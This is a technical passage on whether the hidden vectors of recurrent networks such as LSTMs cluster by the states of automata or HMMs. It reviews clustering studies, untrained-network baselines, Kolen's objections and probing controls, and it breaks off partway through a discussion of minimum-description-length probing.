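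Each language had 50,000 training strings of up to 15 symbols. Training continued until a network had classified 2,000 validation strings perfectly for three epochs in a row, partly because the team expected the extra training to help clusters form. The vectors for clustering also came from the validation strings, with about 10,000 distinct vectors per network. Mean shift and OPTICS are slow, so the team ran them on only a quarter of these vectors.

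Before clustering, the team checked whether a classifier given the true states could separate the hidden vectors by state with flat boundaries. Logistic regression did so without error in 91% of the networks. Linear discriminant analysis, a related method that makes stronger assumptions about the shape of the data, did so in 74%. These figures are for the sampled vectors, and the same boundaries might not work on new ones.

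The clustering results depended heavily on the settings. In the table, n is the number of states in the smallest automaton for the language (8.5 on average), and "perfect" means a weighted ambiguity of zero.

| Method | Mean number of clusters | Mean weighted ambiguity | Perfect networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, k = n | 8.5 | 0.395 | 4% |
| K-means, k = 2n | 16 | 0.200 | 15% |
| K-means, k = 4n | 33 | 0.068 | 32% |
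| K-means, k = 8n | 67 | 0.018 | 58% |
| DBSCAN, ε = 1.5 | 99 | 0.050 | 47% |
| OPTICS | 156 | 0.134 | 1% |
| Mean shift, half the default bandwidth | 37 | 0.073 | 28% |
| Mean shift, a quarter of it | 136 | 0.011 | 96% |
| Mean shift, an eighth of it | 391 | 0.005 | 99% |

K-means with exactly as many clusters as states matched the states perfectly in only 4% of the networks. So the networks usually kept the states apart without giving each one a single compact cluster. Two states can lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary with little space between them, and one state can occupy several distant regions.

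Muškardin and colleagues give a reason to expect several regions per state. They worked out by hand the weights of a simple recurrent network that imitates any given DFA. Its vectors encode the latest *transition*, meaning the previous state and the symbol just read, so a DFA with n states and six symbols needs up to 6n clusters even though the network is perfect. Trained networks seem to do something similar. When the team turned perfect clusterings into automata, these were larger than necessary, but merging equivalent states gave back the original automaton, so the extra clusters were duplicates of real states.

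The result for k = 8n is the most informative for the clustering hypothesis because the average cluster contained about 150 vectors and was very unlikely to be pure by chance. At this setting, all the clusters were pure in 58% of the networks, but the worst network had a weighted ambiguity of 0.67. Because of such cases, Muškardin and colleagues advise against relying on clusters alone in safety-critical applications.

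Mean shift's near-perfect scores are weaker evidence. At the narrowest bandwidth, it made as many as 1,448 clusters from about 2,500 vectors, or fewer than two vectors per cluster. Muškardin and colleagues acknowledge that high purity is trivial in many cases when clusters contain so few vectors. But it isn't trivial in every case. If vectors from eight equally common states were paired at random, seven in eight pairs would contain two different states, and the weighted ambiguity would be about 0.29. Mean shift averaged 0.005 with about six vectors per cluster, so vectors that lie very close together do tend to share a state.

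The number of clusters also depends on how tightly the network groups the vectors of each state. The team added noise to the weights of the hand-built networks and retrained them until they were fully accurate. In 95 such networks, all simple recurrent ones, mean shift at a quarter of the default bandwidth needed 25 clusters on average and was perfect in 93 cases. Networks trained from random weights needed 136, which suggests that ordinary training scatters the vectors of a state more than the task requires.

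At ε = 0.5, DBSCAN's unweighted ambiguity was misleadingly low at 0.002, while its weighted ambiguity was 0.179. The likely cause is that the software gives the same label to all the vectors DBSCAN leaves unassigned. If they count as one cluster, that cluster is large and mixed, but it barely affects the unweighted average, which counts each of some 200 clusters equally.

### What can be said about the LSTMs

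Muškardin and colleagues give exact percentages by network type only for GRUs, which clustered best. Both linear classifiers separated the states perfectly in 88% of the GRUs. Simple networks with ReLU units had the highest average ambiguity, so the LSTMs fell between the two. The code released with *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth* can compute the scores for LSTMs alone.

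The totals do give a lower bound for the LSTMs. The design included 354 LSTMs, and only 66 networks of any type missed the accuracy cutoff, so at least 288 LSTMs remained. Logistic regression failed to separate the states perfectly in 115 networks. Even if all 115 were LSTMs, it succeeded in at least 60% of those that remained. The same reasoning gives at least 81% for mean shift at a quarter of the default bandwidth. It gives no useful bound for k-means, which was imperfect in 567 networks at k = 8n.

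The team also measured ambiguity and accuracy during training. The rank correlation between the two was −0.96 for the LSTM, −0.90 for the GRU and −0.87 for the simple recurrent network. The clusters became purer as the networks learned the language. Since vectors can also form clusters in untrained networks, this is evidence that purity is related to what a network learns. But any two quantities that change steadily during training will correlate strongly, and the team tracked only one network of each type. It is more reassuring that ambiguity stayed constant on strings of 100 to 200 symbols when the LSTM remained accurate on them. Earlier researchers had seen the clusters of simpler networks blur on long strings.

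### Counting the clusters an automaton needs

*Learning with Interpretable Structure from Gated RNN*, by Bo-Jian Hou and Zhi-Hua Zhou, instead judges clusters by how many are needed to build an accurate automaton. Hou and Zhou used k-means to cluster the h vectors of four recurrent designs: LSTMs, GRUs, simple recurrent networks and the minimal gated unit (MGU), which has a single gate. They made each cluster a state of an automaton and, for each cluster and symbol, drew the transition that the network made most often. They then raised k, the number of clusters, until the automaton classified strings well enough. On this view, a design that needs fewer clusters has a more compact set of states.

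In the easier task, the network had to pick out 0110 from the 16 possible four-digit strings of 0s and 1s. The smallest DFA that accepts only this string has six states, but five clusters would be enough because Hou and Zhou add the starting state separately. The MGUs reached perfect accuracy with 6 clusters on average, simple networks with 11, GRUs with 11.2 and LSTMs with 14.6. Among the five LSTMs, the number ranged from 9 to 22.

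Sixteen strings of four symbols give 64 recorded vectors, but at most 30 of these are distinct, because strings that begin alike pass through the same vectors and there are only 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 different beginnings. The average LSTM needed about half as many clusters as it had distinct vectors, which is little evidence of grouping. Hou and Zhou also plotted 400 vectors in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbours together, and saw about nine clusters for the LSTM. If those 400 vectors came from the 100 four-symbol test strings of this task, they also include at most 30 distinct vectors, so some clumping was unavoidable.

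The harder task was to detect three consecutive 0s in strings of 5 to 20 symbols. A DFA needs four states for this: one each for zero, one or two 0s in a row, and one for having seen three. The LSTMs needed 31.8 clusters on average to reach the target, which was only 70% accuracy here. That was more than the MGUs needed (13.6) but far fewer than the simple networks (72.2) and the GRUs (159.4). The GRU average counts three networks that missed the target even with 200 clusters as needing 201.

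Hou and Zhou conclude that a network should have gates, but as few as possible. However, the ranking of the other designs varies between tasks and studies. LSTMs moved from last place on the first task to second place on the second. GRUs came last on the second task, although Muškardin and colleagues found them the easiest to cluster. The measure also doesn't distinguish automata that fail because the clusters are impure from those that fail because they keep only the most frequent transition.

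The paper also applies the method to film reviews, where the best automata had two states. The automata extracted from the LSTMs matched the networks' classifications on about 75% of reviews. In the automata from the MGUs, words such as "wonderful" tended to lead to the accepting state and words such as "dullest" to the rejecting one. However, because the task is yes-or-no, the two clusters may simply correspond to the network's two possible outputs.

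### Clusters in a novel

Natural text has no true states, so researchers can only examine the clusters and try to name them. Krakovna and Doshi-Velez did this on a small scale. They coloured text by ten k-means clusters of LSTM vectors and, alongside, by the ten states of an HMM. Both colourings distinguished spaces, indentation and comment symbols.

In *Interpreting Word-Level Hidden State Behaviour of Character-Level LSTM Language Models*, Hiebert, Peterson and colleagues (2018) trained an LSTM with three layers of 512 units to predict the next character of *War and Peace*. They clustered the top layer's h over the first 50,000 characters using HDBSCAN, which extends DBSCAN to clusters of differing density and, like DBSCAN, can leave some vectors unclustered. With a minimum of 100 vectors per cluster, it found 67 clusters. Many matched clear spelling patterns. One contained letters near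 the start of words beginning with "ex", "ev" or "el", another contained mostly the last letters of words, and a third consisted of the spaces after "he", "she" and "who".

Since the clusters at spaces seemed to carry information about whole words, the team ran the analysis again on spaces and line breaks only, over 250,000 characters, and found 70 clusters. They compared these with the parts of speech that an automatic tagger assigned to the preceding words. One cluster contained 90% of the modal verbs, such as "will", "could" and "shall". Another contained only past-tense verbs that follow a quotation, such as "replied" and "exclaimed", and held 4.5% of all past-tense verbs in the sample. The LSTM also had a cluster for the possessive "'s" that excluded the "'s" in "it's".

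Most of the clusters (71%) were less abstract, and either contained only one or two different words or depended on the preceding punctuation. Hiebert and colleagues also found no cluster defined by the following characters without some pattern in the preceding ones. A perfect predictor does not need to separate two pasts with the same future, so clusters tied to particular words may reflect recent input more than any state of the text. We can't tell whether they do without a reference model, and a reader who examines 70 clusters will find meaning in some of them.

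### Why success on automata may not carry over to HMMs

A network that has learned a regular language must use different hidden vectors for any two DFA states that can lead to different answers on the same remaining input. A network trained on HMM data may instead encode a continuously varying probability distribution over the latent states, without a separate region of hidden space for each state.

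No study appears to have clustered the vectors of an LSTM trained on data from a non-unifilar HMM and scored the clusters against the latent states, though several come close. Liu, Lin and Reid (2019) compared the hidden states of LSTM and HMM language models in *Improving the Performance of the LSTM and HMM Model via Hybridization* and concluded that an HMM can approximate an LSTM, but language has no known latent states to check against. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) describes how to turn a recurrent network's vectors into discrete states, with k-means as one option. The method chooses states that predict the next observation well, and these need not match the environment's latent states.

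The closest experiment on HMM data, by Torre and colleagues, used simple recurrent networks. They defined clusters as regions where a network keeps favouring the same output for more than eight steps on average, rather than finding them with a clustering algorithm. This definition refers to the output, which partly explains why the regions matched the kinds of output and not the latent states.

In the two-state example with states A and B, an observer who starts at even odds and sees three symbols can hold eight different beliefs in A: 0.05, 0.16, 0.25, 0.44, 0.56, 0.75, 0.84 and 0.95. If a network stored exactly this number, k-means with k = 2 would divide the values at 0.5, and its two clusters would agree perfectly with the more likely state. But the gap around 0.5 is not unusually wide, and DBSCAN with a radius of 0.2 would put all eight values in one cluster. As the observer sees more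 symbols, the gaps fill in, until the possible beliefs come arbitrarily close to every value between about 0.04 and 0.96. Agreement between k-means clusters and likely states is therefore no evidence that the network has discrete states.

The scores would also have to be judged differently. Even if each of the eight beliefs had its own cluster, each cluster would contain vectors from both latent states, because the symbols don't determine which state the process is in. In a large sample the weighted ambiguity would be about 0.57. Two clusters, one for each best guess, would score 0.67, and two clusters based only on the latest symbol would score 0.72. Any of these scores would count as a failure on a regular language, but here 0.57 is the best possible score for three symbols. An algorithm could score zero only by making its clusters so small that each happened to contain vectors from just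 one latent state.

The mismatch is even greater for Mess3. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) contrasts Mess3's three generating states with its uncountably many causal states, which no finite set of clusters can represent exactly. For a unifilar process such as Zero-One-Random, zero ambiguity is again the right target from the third symbol on.

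## Clusters that come from the architecture or the measurement

A recurrent network's hidden vectors can form clusters that match a model's states before the network is trained. In a trained network, the number of clusters and the apparent transitions between them can depend on how a researcher divides the vector space. In both cases, the match is weak evidence of what the network has learned.

### Why an untrained network has clusters

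Consider a network whose hidden vector is a single number h between 0 and 1. It reads symbols x, each 0 or 1, and updates h by a rule that no one has trained:

```
h' = 0.3h + 0.7x
```

After a 0, h lies between 0 and 0.3, and after a 1, it lies between 0.7 and 1. Values between 0.3 and 0.7 never occur, so the vectors form one cluster for each latest symbol. Each cluster splits again according to the symbol before:

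| Last two symbols | Range of h |
|---|---|
| 00 | 0 to 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.21 to 0.30 |
| 01 | 0.70 to 0.79 |
| 11 | 0.91 to 1 |

Two sequences that end in the same two symbols give values of h within 0.09 of each other, whatever came before, because each shared symbol multiplies the distance between those values by 0.3.

Suppose this network reads the output of the HMM with latent states A and B. Labeling the upper cluster A and the lower cluster B will be correct 80% of the time, since the latest symbol alone gives that accuracy. Using eight clusters, one for each combination of the last three symbols, raises the accuracy to about 82%. The highest possible accuracy is about 83%, so the untrained network looks as if it had almost learned the latent states.

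Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén give the general rule in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections*. An update is a *contraction* if it multiplies the distance between any two hidden vectors by at most C, for some fixed C below 1. If the update for every symbol is a contraction, two sequences that share their last L symbols produce hidden vectors at most C^L × D apart, where D is the largest distance between any two vectors in the space. They prove that a machine that uses only the last L symbols can then approximate the network to any desired accuracy if L is large enough.

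*The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (Kolen, 1994) used this idea to reinterpret a well-known result. Earlier researchers had trained a recurrent network on strings from the Reber grammar, a small automaton used in psychology experiments. They attributed the clusters in its state vectors to training, although their own plot from before training already showed clustering by the latest symbol. Kolen drew the weights of a two-unit network at random and, without training it, fed it every Reber string of up to eight symbols. The state vectors clustered by the last two symbols read. In the Reber grammar those two symbols determine the automaton's state, so the clusters also matched the automaton's states.

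Kolen explained the clusters using iterated function systems, which are sets of contracting maps applied in varying order. Each input symbol selects one map, and a vector's position encodes which maps were applied most recently. The fractal of beliefs for Mess3 arises similarly. Kolen concluded that the most cited discovery about trained recurrent networks was "a property independent of its training" and that training may largely adjust how the output layer reads clusters that are already there.

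### How well untrained networks predict

The clusters of an untrained network can be good enough to make predictions. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková (2004), in *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested this on Elman networks, a simple recurrent design without gates. The networks had 16 recurrent units and random starting weights between −0.5 and 0.5, which are small enough to make the update a contraction. The team extracted a predictive model from each network in four steps:

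1. Run the network over the training sequence and record the hidden vector after each symbol.
2. Divide the vectors into up to 300 regions with k-means.
3. Count which symbols came next in each region, and turn the counts into probabilities.
4. To predict a new sequence, run the network over it and use the probabilities of whichever region the current vector is in.

The recurrent weights of an untrained network stay random, so only the regions and counts depend on the data. The team compared these models with variable-length Markov models, which predict from the last few symbols and use a longer context only where it noticeably changes the prediction. The Markov models had up to 300 contexts, to match the 300 regions.

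One data set recorded changes in the intensity of a chaotic laser, converted to four symbols, with 8,000 symbols for training and 2,000 for testing. The other contained artificial strings such as 1243, in which a series of 1s and 2s is followed by its mirror image in 3s and 4s. To predict the second half of a long string, a network has to remember the whole first half, so no fixed number of recent symbols is enough. The scores below measure surprise per symbol, where 0 is perfect prediction and 1 is the score for guessing evenly among the four symbols. The networks' scores are averages over ten runs.

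| Predictor | Laser | Mirror strings |
|---|---|---|
| Best variable-length Markov model | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| Model extracted from untrained networks | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Trained networks | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Model extracted from trained networks | 0.14 | 0.51 |

On the laser data, the untrained networks did slightly better than the Markov model, and training improved the score by only 0.03. On the mirror strings, training closed roughly four-fifths of the gap between the untrained networks' score and the best possible score of about 0.48. A researcher couldn't have told from the trained networks' scores alone which data set had required them to learn more than a memory of recent symbols.

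### How far the argument carries to LSTMs

In an LSTM, contraction depends mainly on the forget gate, which multiplies the old cell vector at every step. After ten steps, about 0.1% of an old entry is left if the gate stays at 0.5, and about 60% if it stays at 0.95. The other gates also affect contraction, because the old output vector affects every gate.

Miller and Hardt (2018), in *Stable Recurrent Models*, proved that an LSTM's update is a contraction over several steps if its recurrent weights are small enough. The limit tightens as the forget gates approach 1. If no forget gate exceeds 0.5, the absolute recurrent weights into each forget gate must sum to less than 0.25. Typical initial weights are much larger. With PyTorch's default initialization, they sum to about 3.5 in a network with 50 units. The proof therefore doesn't cover ordinary untrained LSTMs, although they may still behave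 similarly.

*Scalable Online Recurrent Learning Using Columnar Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper, reports an experiment on LSTMs with PyTorch's default weights, whose forget gates start near 0.5. The experimenters set every entry of the state to 1 and fed the network zeros. The state was close to zero within five steps when the gates had no constant terms, and settled at a nonzero constant when they did. This suggests that such LSTMs quickly lose information about their starting state, but it does not show that their vectors cluster by recent symbols.

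The evidence on recent symbols comes from experiments on language. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained classifiers to identify a nearby word from the hidden vector of a word in a sentence. The classifiers were more accurate with vectors from untrained LSTMs than with those from any trained LSTM in the study, so random weights preserve the identity of nearby inputs in a form a classifier can read. Most of these LSTMs read sentences in both directions, so "nearby" includes later words. No one appears to have repeated the experiment of Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková with LSTMs on HMM data.

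Some random LSTMs lose information more slowly. In *Gating creates slow modes and controls phase-space complexity in GRUs and LSTMs*, Can, Krishnamurthy and Schwab (2020) analysed large LSTMs with random weights and no input, and found that the forget gate can create many directions in which a disturbance barely shrinks from one step to the next. How long an untrained LSTM retains information about its past therefore depends on how the experimenter sets the starting weights and constant terms.

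Training can also move an LSTM away from contraction, as the cells with forget gates above 0.9 in the study by Karpathy and colleagues suggest. Miller and Hardt trained LSTMs with and without a constraint that kept the update a contraction. The constraint made no difference in predicting Bach chorales, but on newspaper text it worsened character prediction from 1.4 to 1.9 bits per character. On tasks like the chorales, where remembering recent symbols is enough, even a well-trained LSTM may have no clusters beyond those that reflect recent symbols.

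### Kolen's two objections

A year before his account of where clusters come from, Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1993) that they can be misleading even in a trained network. His argument starts from the definition of a state in automata theory, where two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Researchers who treat a cluster as a state assume that nearby vectors meet this condition.

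Some networks violate it because they are sensitive to initial conditions, meaning that tiny differences between vectors grow rapidly. Kolen's example has three recurrent units and no input. Its output is A when the first unit is negative and B otherwise. He started the network from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01 and followed them:

- At the start, all the points give output A. After one step they all give B, and after ten steps they all give A again.
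- After 17 steps, the points lie on both sides of the boundary, so some give A and others B.
- After 50 steps, they have spread over the whole region that the network visits in the long run.

A clustering algorithm would probably have put the 1,000 starting points in one cluster, although their futures differ. Using smaller clusters only delays when points in the same cluster move apart. If distances double at each step, making the clusters a thousand times narrower adds about ten steps.

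This error is a particular problem in comparisons with HMMs because it makes a deterministic network look random. Another of Kolen's examples is the rule x' = 4x(1 − x), which outputs A when x is below 0.5 and B when it is above. The rule is deterministic, but from a typical starting value its outputs have the same statistics as fair coin tosses. A researcher who treated the two regions as states would see apparently random switches between them and could mistake the system for an HMM.

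Kolen's other objection concerns measurement. In the example, a point moves around a circle at constant speed, and an observer notes at regular intervals whether it is on the right (r) or the left (l). If the point turns 40 degrees between observations, each half-turn produces four or five identical symbols, as in rrrrlllll. Other speeds give longer or shorter runs, but a run of r's and the following run of l's never differ in length by more than one. The set of sequences over all speeds is a *context-free* language. No finite automaton can recognise it, because that would require counting without limit.

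If the observer divides the same circle into three regions instead of two, the point produces runs of r, c and l of nearly equal length. The set of these sequences is *context-sensitive*, a more complex class. The point moves as before, so the difference comes entirely from the observer's choice of regions.

The one-number network shows that the number of states in a single network can be arbitrary. Its vectors form two clusters when grouped by the last symbol, four when grouped by the last two, and eight when grouped by the last three. At every level, the narrowest gap between clusters is four-thirds as wide as a cluster. The three clusterings are therefore equally well separated, and the vectors give no reason to choose one number of states over another. The circle example doesn't show this for a single network, because it pools points that move at many speeds.

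### Replies to Kolen

Kolen conceded that the objections matter less to an engineer who only wants a working automaton and will discard the network afterwards. Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková replied with extracted models that use clusters to estimate the next symbol but still use the original network to compute every transition between vectors. They think the clusters of an untrained network are meaningful because they group input histories that are likely to have similar futures. They accept that replacing the network's transitions with a compact automaton may be questionable.

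Later experiments also suggest that sensitivity to initial conditions is a smaller problem when a network is reading symbols. Laurent and von Brecht (2016), in *A recurrent neural network without chaos*, trained an LSTM with 228 units on newspaper text. Two trajectories that started almost together soon diverged when the input was replaced with zeros, but when the network read real text, two that started far apart came together after about 70 steps. Vakilipourtakalou and Mou (2020), in *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?*, found no chaos in LSTMs trained on *Anna Karenina*, even without input, and concluded that chaos requires particular weights. The result with real text is more relevant here because an LSTM that reads HMM data receives a symbol at every step, although that result comes from a single network.

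This reply is in tension with the argument about untrained networks. Kolen's first objection largely doesn't apply to an LSTM if its trajectories converge when the network receives the same symbols. But the same convergence places the hidden states for sequences with the same recent symbols close together, whether or not the network has learned anything about latent states.

A perfect predictor's beliefs often converge too, so convergence isn't a fault in itself. If one observer of the A and B process is certain that it is in A and another is certain that it is in B, the probabilities they assign to A differ by 1. As both see the symbol 1 three times, the difference falls to 0.67, then 0.29, then 0.09. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models*, a 2026 paper, builds contraction into recurrent networks so that their estimates don't depend on an arbitrary starting state. Clusters by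 recent symbols can therefore be partly correct, and researchers need controls to find out whether training has added anything to them.

### Controls and the errors they catch

An *untrained baseline* shows which clusters the architecture produces without training. The researcher repeats the analysis on networks with random weights, using the same sequences, state vector (h or c) and clustering settings. The random weights should come from the same distribution as the trained network's starting weights, because an LSTM with different forget gates may retain more or less of the past. Muškardin and colleagues found that ambiguity fell during training, which suggests that training adds to the initial clusters, but a full comparison would need scores from many untrained networks.

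The measured difference between trained and untrained LSTMs can also depend on how much labelled data the analysis uses. In Zhang and Bowman's study, classifiers trained on all the available labels identified parts of speech from untrained LSTMs with about 94% accuracy, three percentage points below the best trained model. With 1% of the labels, the gap was about 20 points. Zhang and Bowman attribute the untrained networks' high score to the classifiers memorising combinations of neighbouring words.

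A trained LSTM's clusters may match the latent states better than an untrained network's only because training gave the LSTM a longer or clearer record of recent symbols. A *recent-symbol baseline* tests for this. The researcher groups positions by their last k symbols, without using the network, and labels each group with its most common latent state. *What do you learn from context?*, a 2019 study of language models that include an LSTM, uses a similar control, a classifier whose context is limited to one or two words on either side of the target.

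A baseline that uses only the most recent symbols can be hard to beat on HMM data. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) proved in *Prediction with a Short Memory* that, for an HMM with n latent states, a model that uses only the last (log n)/ε symbols has an average error within ε of the best possible predictor's. With two latent states, 20 symbols are enough to come within 0.05 bits, however slowly the HMM switches between states.

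A network can score highly at identifying the hidden state even if it remembers only recent symbols. In the Even Process, the state depends on whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. If the process emits 0 and 1 equally often whenever it has a choice, the last ten symbols identify the state unless they are all 1s, which happens about 3% of the time. Using only those ten symbols, it is therefore possible to identify the state with about 99% accuracy. To find out whether a network uses more than the last ten symbols, researchers have to score the long runs of 1s separately. On those runs, the ten-symbol baseline is right only two-thirds of the time, while a network that tracks the state is always right.

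*Longer test sequences* show when clusters separate the states only over short stretches. When the one-number network reads the Even Process, h is between 0.70 and 0.79 after a 0 and one 1, between 0.91 and 0.94 after two 1s, and about 0.98 after three. On test strings with at most four 1s in a row, each count of 1s has its own cluster, and each cluster contains only one state. But the values after ten and eleven 1s differ by less than 0.00001, so any practical clustering mixes the two states. Longer sequences can also expose sensitivity to initial conditions. Kolen's 1,000 points still agreed after ten steps, so a ten-step test would have missed the split at step 17. The LSTM that Muškardin and colleagues tested on strings of 100 to 200 symbols passed this kind of check.

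Finally, comparing *several cluster resolutions* can show whether the number of states comes from the clustering settings. Muškardin and colleagues got near-perfect results from mean shift at narrow bandwidths, but at the default bandwidth it separated the states perfectly in only 16 of 1,350 networks. Either result alone would be misleading. If a network has a definite set of states, finer clusterings should only produce duplicates of them, and merging clusters with the same future behaviour should give the same machine each time. In the one-number network, by contrast, each finer clustering distinguishes one more past symbol, and on data such as the A and B process those extra distinctions change the predictions.

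## Predicting the current latent state from the hidden vector

A *classification probe* learns from labelled examples to predict the latent state from the hidden vector. Unlike a clustering algorithm, it doesn't need the vectors to form groups, but it can score well for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned.

### Training a probe

1. Freeze the network's weights, so that training the probe can't change the vectors.
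2. Run the network on new sequences from the HMM. After each symbol, save the hidden vector and a label for the latent state.
3. Divide the sequences into a training set and a test set.
4. Train a linear classifier on the vectors in the training set.
5. Report the share of test vectors that the classifier labels correctly.

The usual classifier gives each latent state k a list of weights a_k and a constant b_k, then turns the resulting scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

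```
p(k | h) = exp(a_k · h + b_k) / Σ_j exp(a_j · h + b_j)
```

Training adjusts the probe's weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible. The probe predicts the state with the highest score a_k · h + b_k, so the boundary between any two states is flat. For three latent states and a vector of 64 numbers, the probe has 3 × 64 + 3 = 195 parameters.

The division in step 3 should keep each sequence whole. In the A and B process, the latent state stays the same nine times out of ten, and consecutive vectors from one sequence can be similar. If the researcher assigned single steps to the two sets at random, many test vectors would have a close neighbour with the same label in the training set. The probe could then score above the accuracy ceiling, which is a sign of a leak when the test set is large.

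Short sequences are a problem even when the data are split by whole sequences, because every sequence that begins 110, for example, gives the same vector at step three. With two symbols and sequences of length eight, there are only 510 different beginnings, so most test vectors also occur in the training set. A linear classifier on 256 numbers can assign any labels to 257 affinely independent vectors, so a high score may come largely from memorizing the training vectors. Longer sequences reduce the problem, as does holding out every sequence that shares certain beginnings.

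### Three possible labels

With artificial data, the researcher can save the generator's true latent state. A probe trained on this label measures how much information the hidden vector contains about the process. Even with a perfect network, the probe's accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, which is about 83% in the A and B example.

A probe can also be trained to predict the most probable state given the symbols so far, calculated using the belief update. The past symbols completely determine this label, so the highest possible score is 100%. This probe tests whether the network has computed the best guess its input allows.

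The remaining option is to use the *Viterbi path*, the single series of latent states that best explains the whole sequence, including later symbols. *Incorporating Transformer and LSTM to Kalman Filter with EM algorithm* (2021) distinguishes the same tasks: filtering estimates a state from past observations, smoothing estimates it from all of them, and the Viterbi algorithm finds a best path. The path can provide labels for real data, where nobody knows the true states and a fitted HMM has to supply them, but these labels can depend on symbols the LSTM has not yet read. For example, after the A and B process has produced 110, the most probable current state is A, with a belief of 0.56. If the next two symbols are 00, the Viterbi path is AABBB, which puts the process in B at the third step. If they are 11, the path is AAAAA. An LSTM that reads from left to right has the same vector at the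 third step in both cases, so no probe can get both labels right.

Using the most probable state as the label, rather than the true state, leaves far more room to detect memory of earlier symbols. After three symbols, a rule that uses only the latest symbol predicts the true state with 80% accuracy, and the best possible accuracy is 82%. The same rule predicts the most probable state with 81% accuracy, and the best possible accuracy is 100%. However, the most probable state depends on which HMM the researcher uses, since two HMMs that generate the same sequences can differ in which state is most probable.

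### Decoding the states of automata

For a DFA with a known starting state, all three labels agree, so Michalenko and colleagues had only one label to predict at each step for their roughly 500 regular languages. Their *decoding function* f maps a network's hidden vectors to the states of the smallest DFA for the language. Its *decoding accuracy* is the share of steps at which f(h_t) equals the true state q_t, calculated for each string and then averaged over strings.

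A decoder can name states correctly without respecting the automaton's transitions, so they also measured *transitional accuracy*. This takes the decoded state before a symbol a_t, applies the DFA's transition function δ, and checks the result against the decoded state afterwards:

```
f(h_{t+1}) = δ(f(h_t), a_t)
```

The paper tests two linear decoders, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, and two nonlinear ones, a support vector machine with curved boundaries and small neural networks. In a statistical test across the languages, the nonlinear decoders were no more accurate than the linear ones. Accuracy on the DFA's own states was "in general not very high", and it fell as the automata grew. The paper plots these accuracies but gives no overall average. Even a nonlinear decoder with more parameters than it needed never fitted its training vectors perfectly, which suggests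 that some different states had nearly identical hidden vectors.

Michalenko and colleagues responded by merging states. Their algorithm tries every pair, merges the one that gives the highest decoding accuracy, and repeats until two "superstates" are left. Merging always makes the task easier, and with only one state left any decoder would always be right, so they compared their algorithm with random merging. Their algorithm needed fewer merges, relative to the number of states, to reach 90% accuracy.

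The merges often made sense. In a language of simple email addresses, the algorithm merged two states that each stand for a run of letters from a to d, at different places in the address. In a language of dates, it tended to merge states that stand for the same position in the string.

These merges also indicate imperfect learning, because a network that can't tell two states of the smallest DFA apart must misclassify some string. The team trained each network on about 1,000 strings. Half were outside the language, made by swapping or shuffling the characters of accepted strings, and these may rarely have exposed the confusion. Muškardin and colleagues, who trained on 50,000 strings per language, found that flat boundaries separated all the states in 91% of their networks without any merging. The comparison is loose because their networks included LSTMs and GRUs, whereas they report that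 Michalenko's team used Elman networks. The earlier study is therefore direct evidence about simple recurrent networks, but not about LSTMs.

### What to compare a score with

The accuracy ceiling, a recent-symbol baseline and an untrained baseline show how much of a score could reflect what the network has learned, but not how much the probe has learned by itself.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, a language model built from LSTMs that read in both directions, for the part of speech of each word. For the *control task*, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the same 45 tags used for parts of speech, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. No network could have learned these assignments from language, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised each word's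 tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first LSTM layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task and more than 20 points more accurate on the random one. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which one looks better. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective.

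This design doesn't carry over directly to HMM data. With an alphabet of two symbols, a probe can easily learn a random label for each symbol, because it can read the latest symbol from almost any hidden vector. A closer equivalent would give a random label to each combination of, say, the last five symbols. If a probe predicted those labels as accurately as the latent states, a record of recent input would be enough to explain its success on the states.

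*Refit the Probe* (2026), which studies state tracking in networks including transformers and Mamba models, uses a different control. Each sequence receives the whole series of labels from another sequence. On a parity task, where the state is whether a count is odd or even, control probes stayed at 50% while real probes reached at least 99.97%. This control can reveal leaks, but it is easier to pass than Hewitt and Liang's. Labels from another sequence have no connection with the symbols the network read, so even a probe with a huge memory will fail on new sequences.

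A probe may also rely on a state's position in the sequence. If every Zero-One-Random sequence started in S_0, the number of symbols read would give the latent state exactly, and a probe could score perfectly on a network that only counted steps. Starting each sequence in a random state prevents this. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of large language models, controls for position by shuffling the real labels only among cases at the same position.

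*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task. The control task therefore differs from real tagging in more than whether its labels are meaningful. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. In its experiments, replacing the trained network with a random one substantially lowered accuracy on the control task. A trained network can evidently make memorising easier, so low selectivity doesn't prove that a network lacks the property.

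### Measuring the effort a probe needs

Hewitt and Liang had to choose a probe size that made the difference between real and random labels visible. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. The message is short if the vectors are informative and the rule connecting them to the labels is easy to learn.

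In the *online code*, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block of t_1 labels costs log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of possible labels, because the receiver has no probe yet. Both sides then train the same probe on that block and use its probabilities to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far after each block. The total over S − 1 further blocks is

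```
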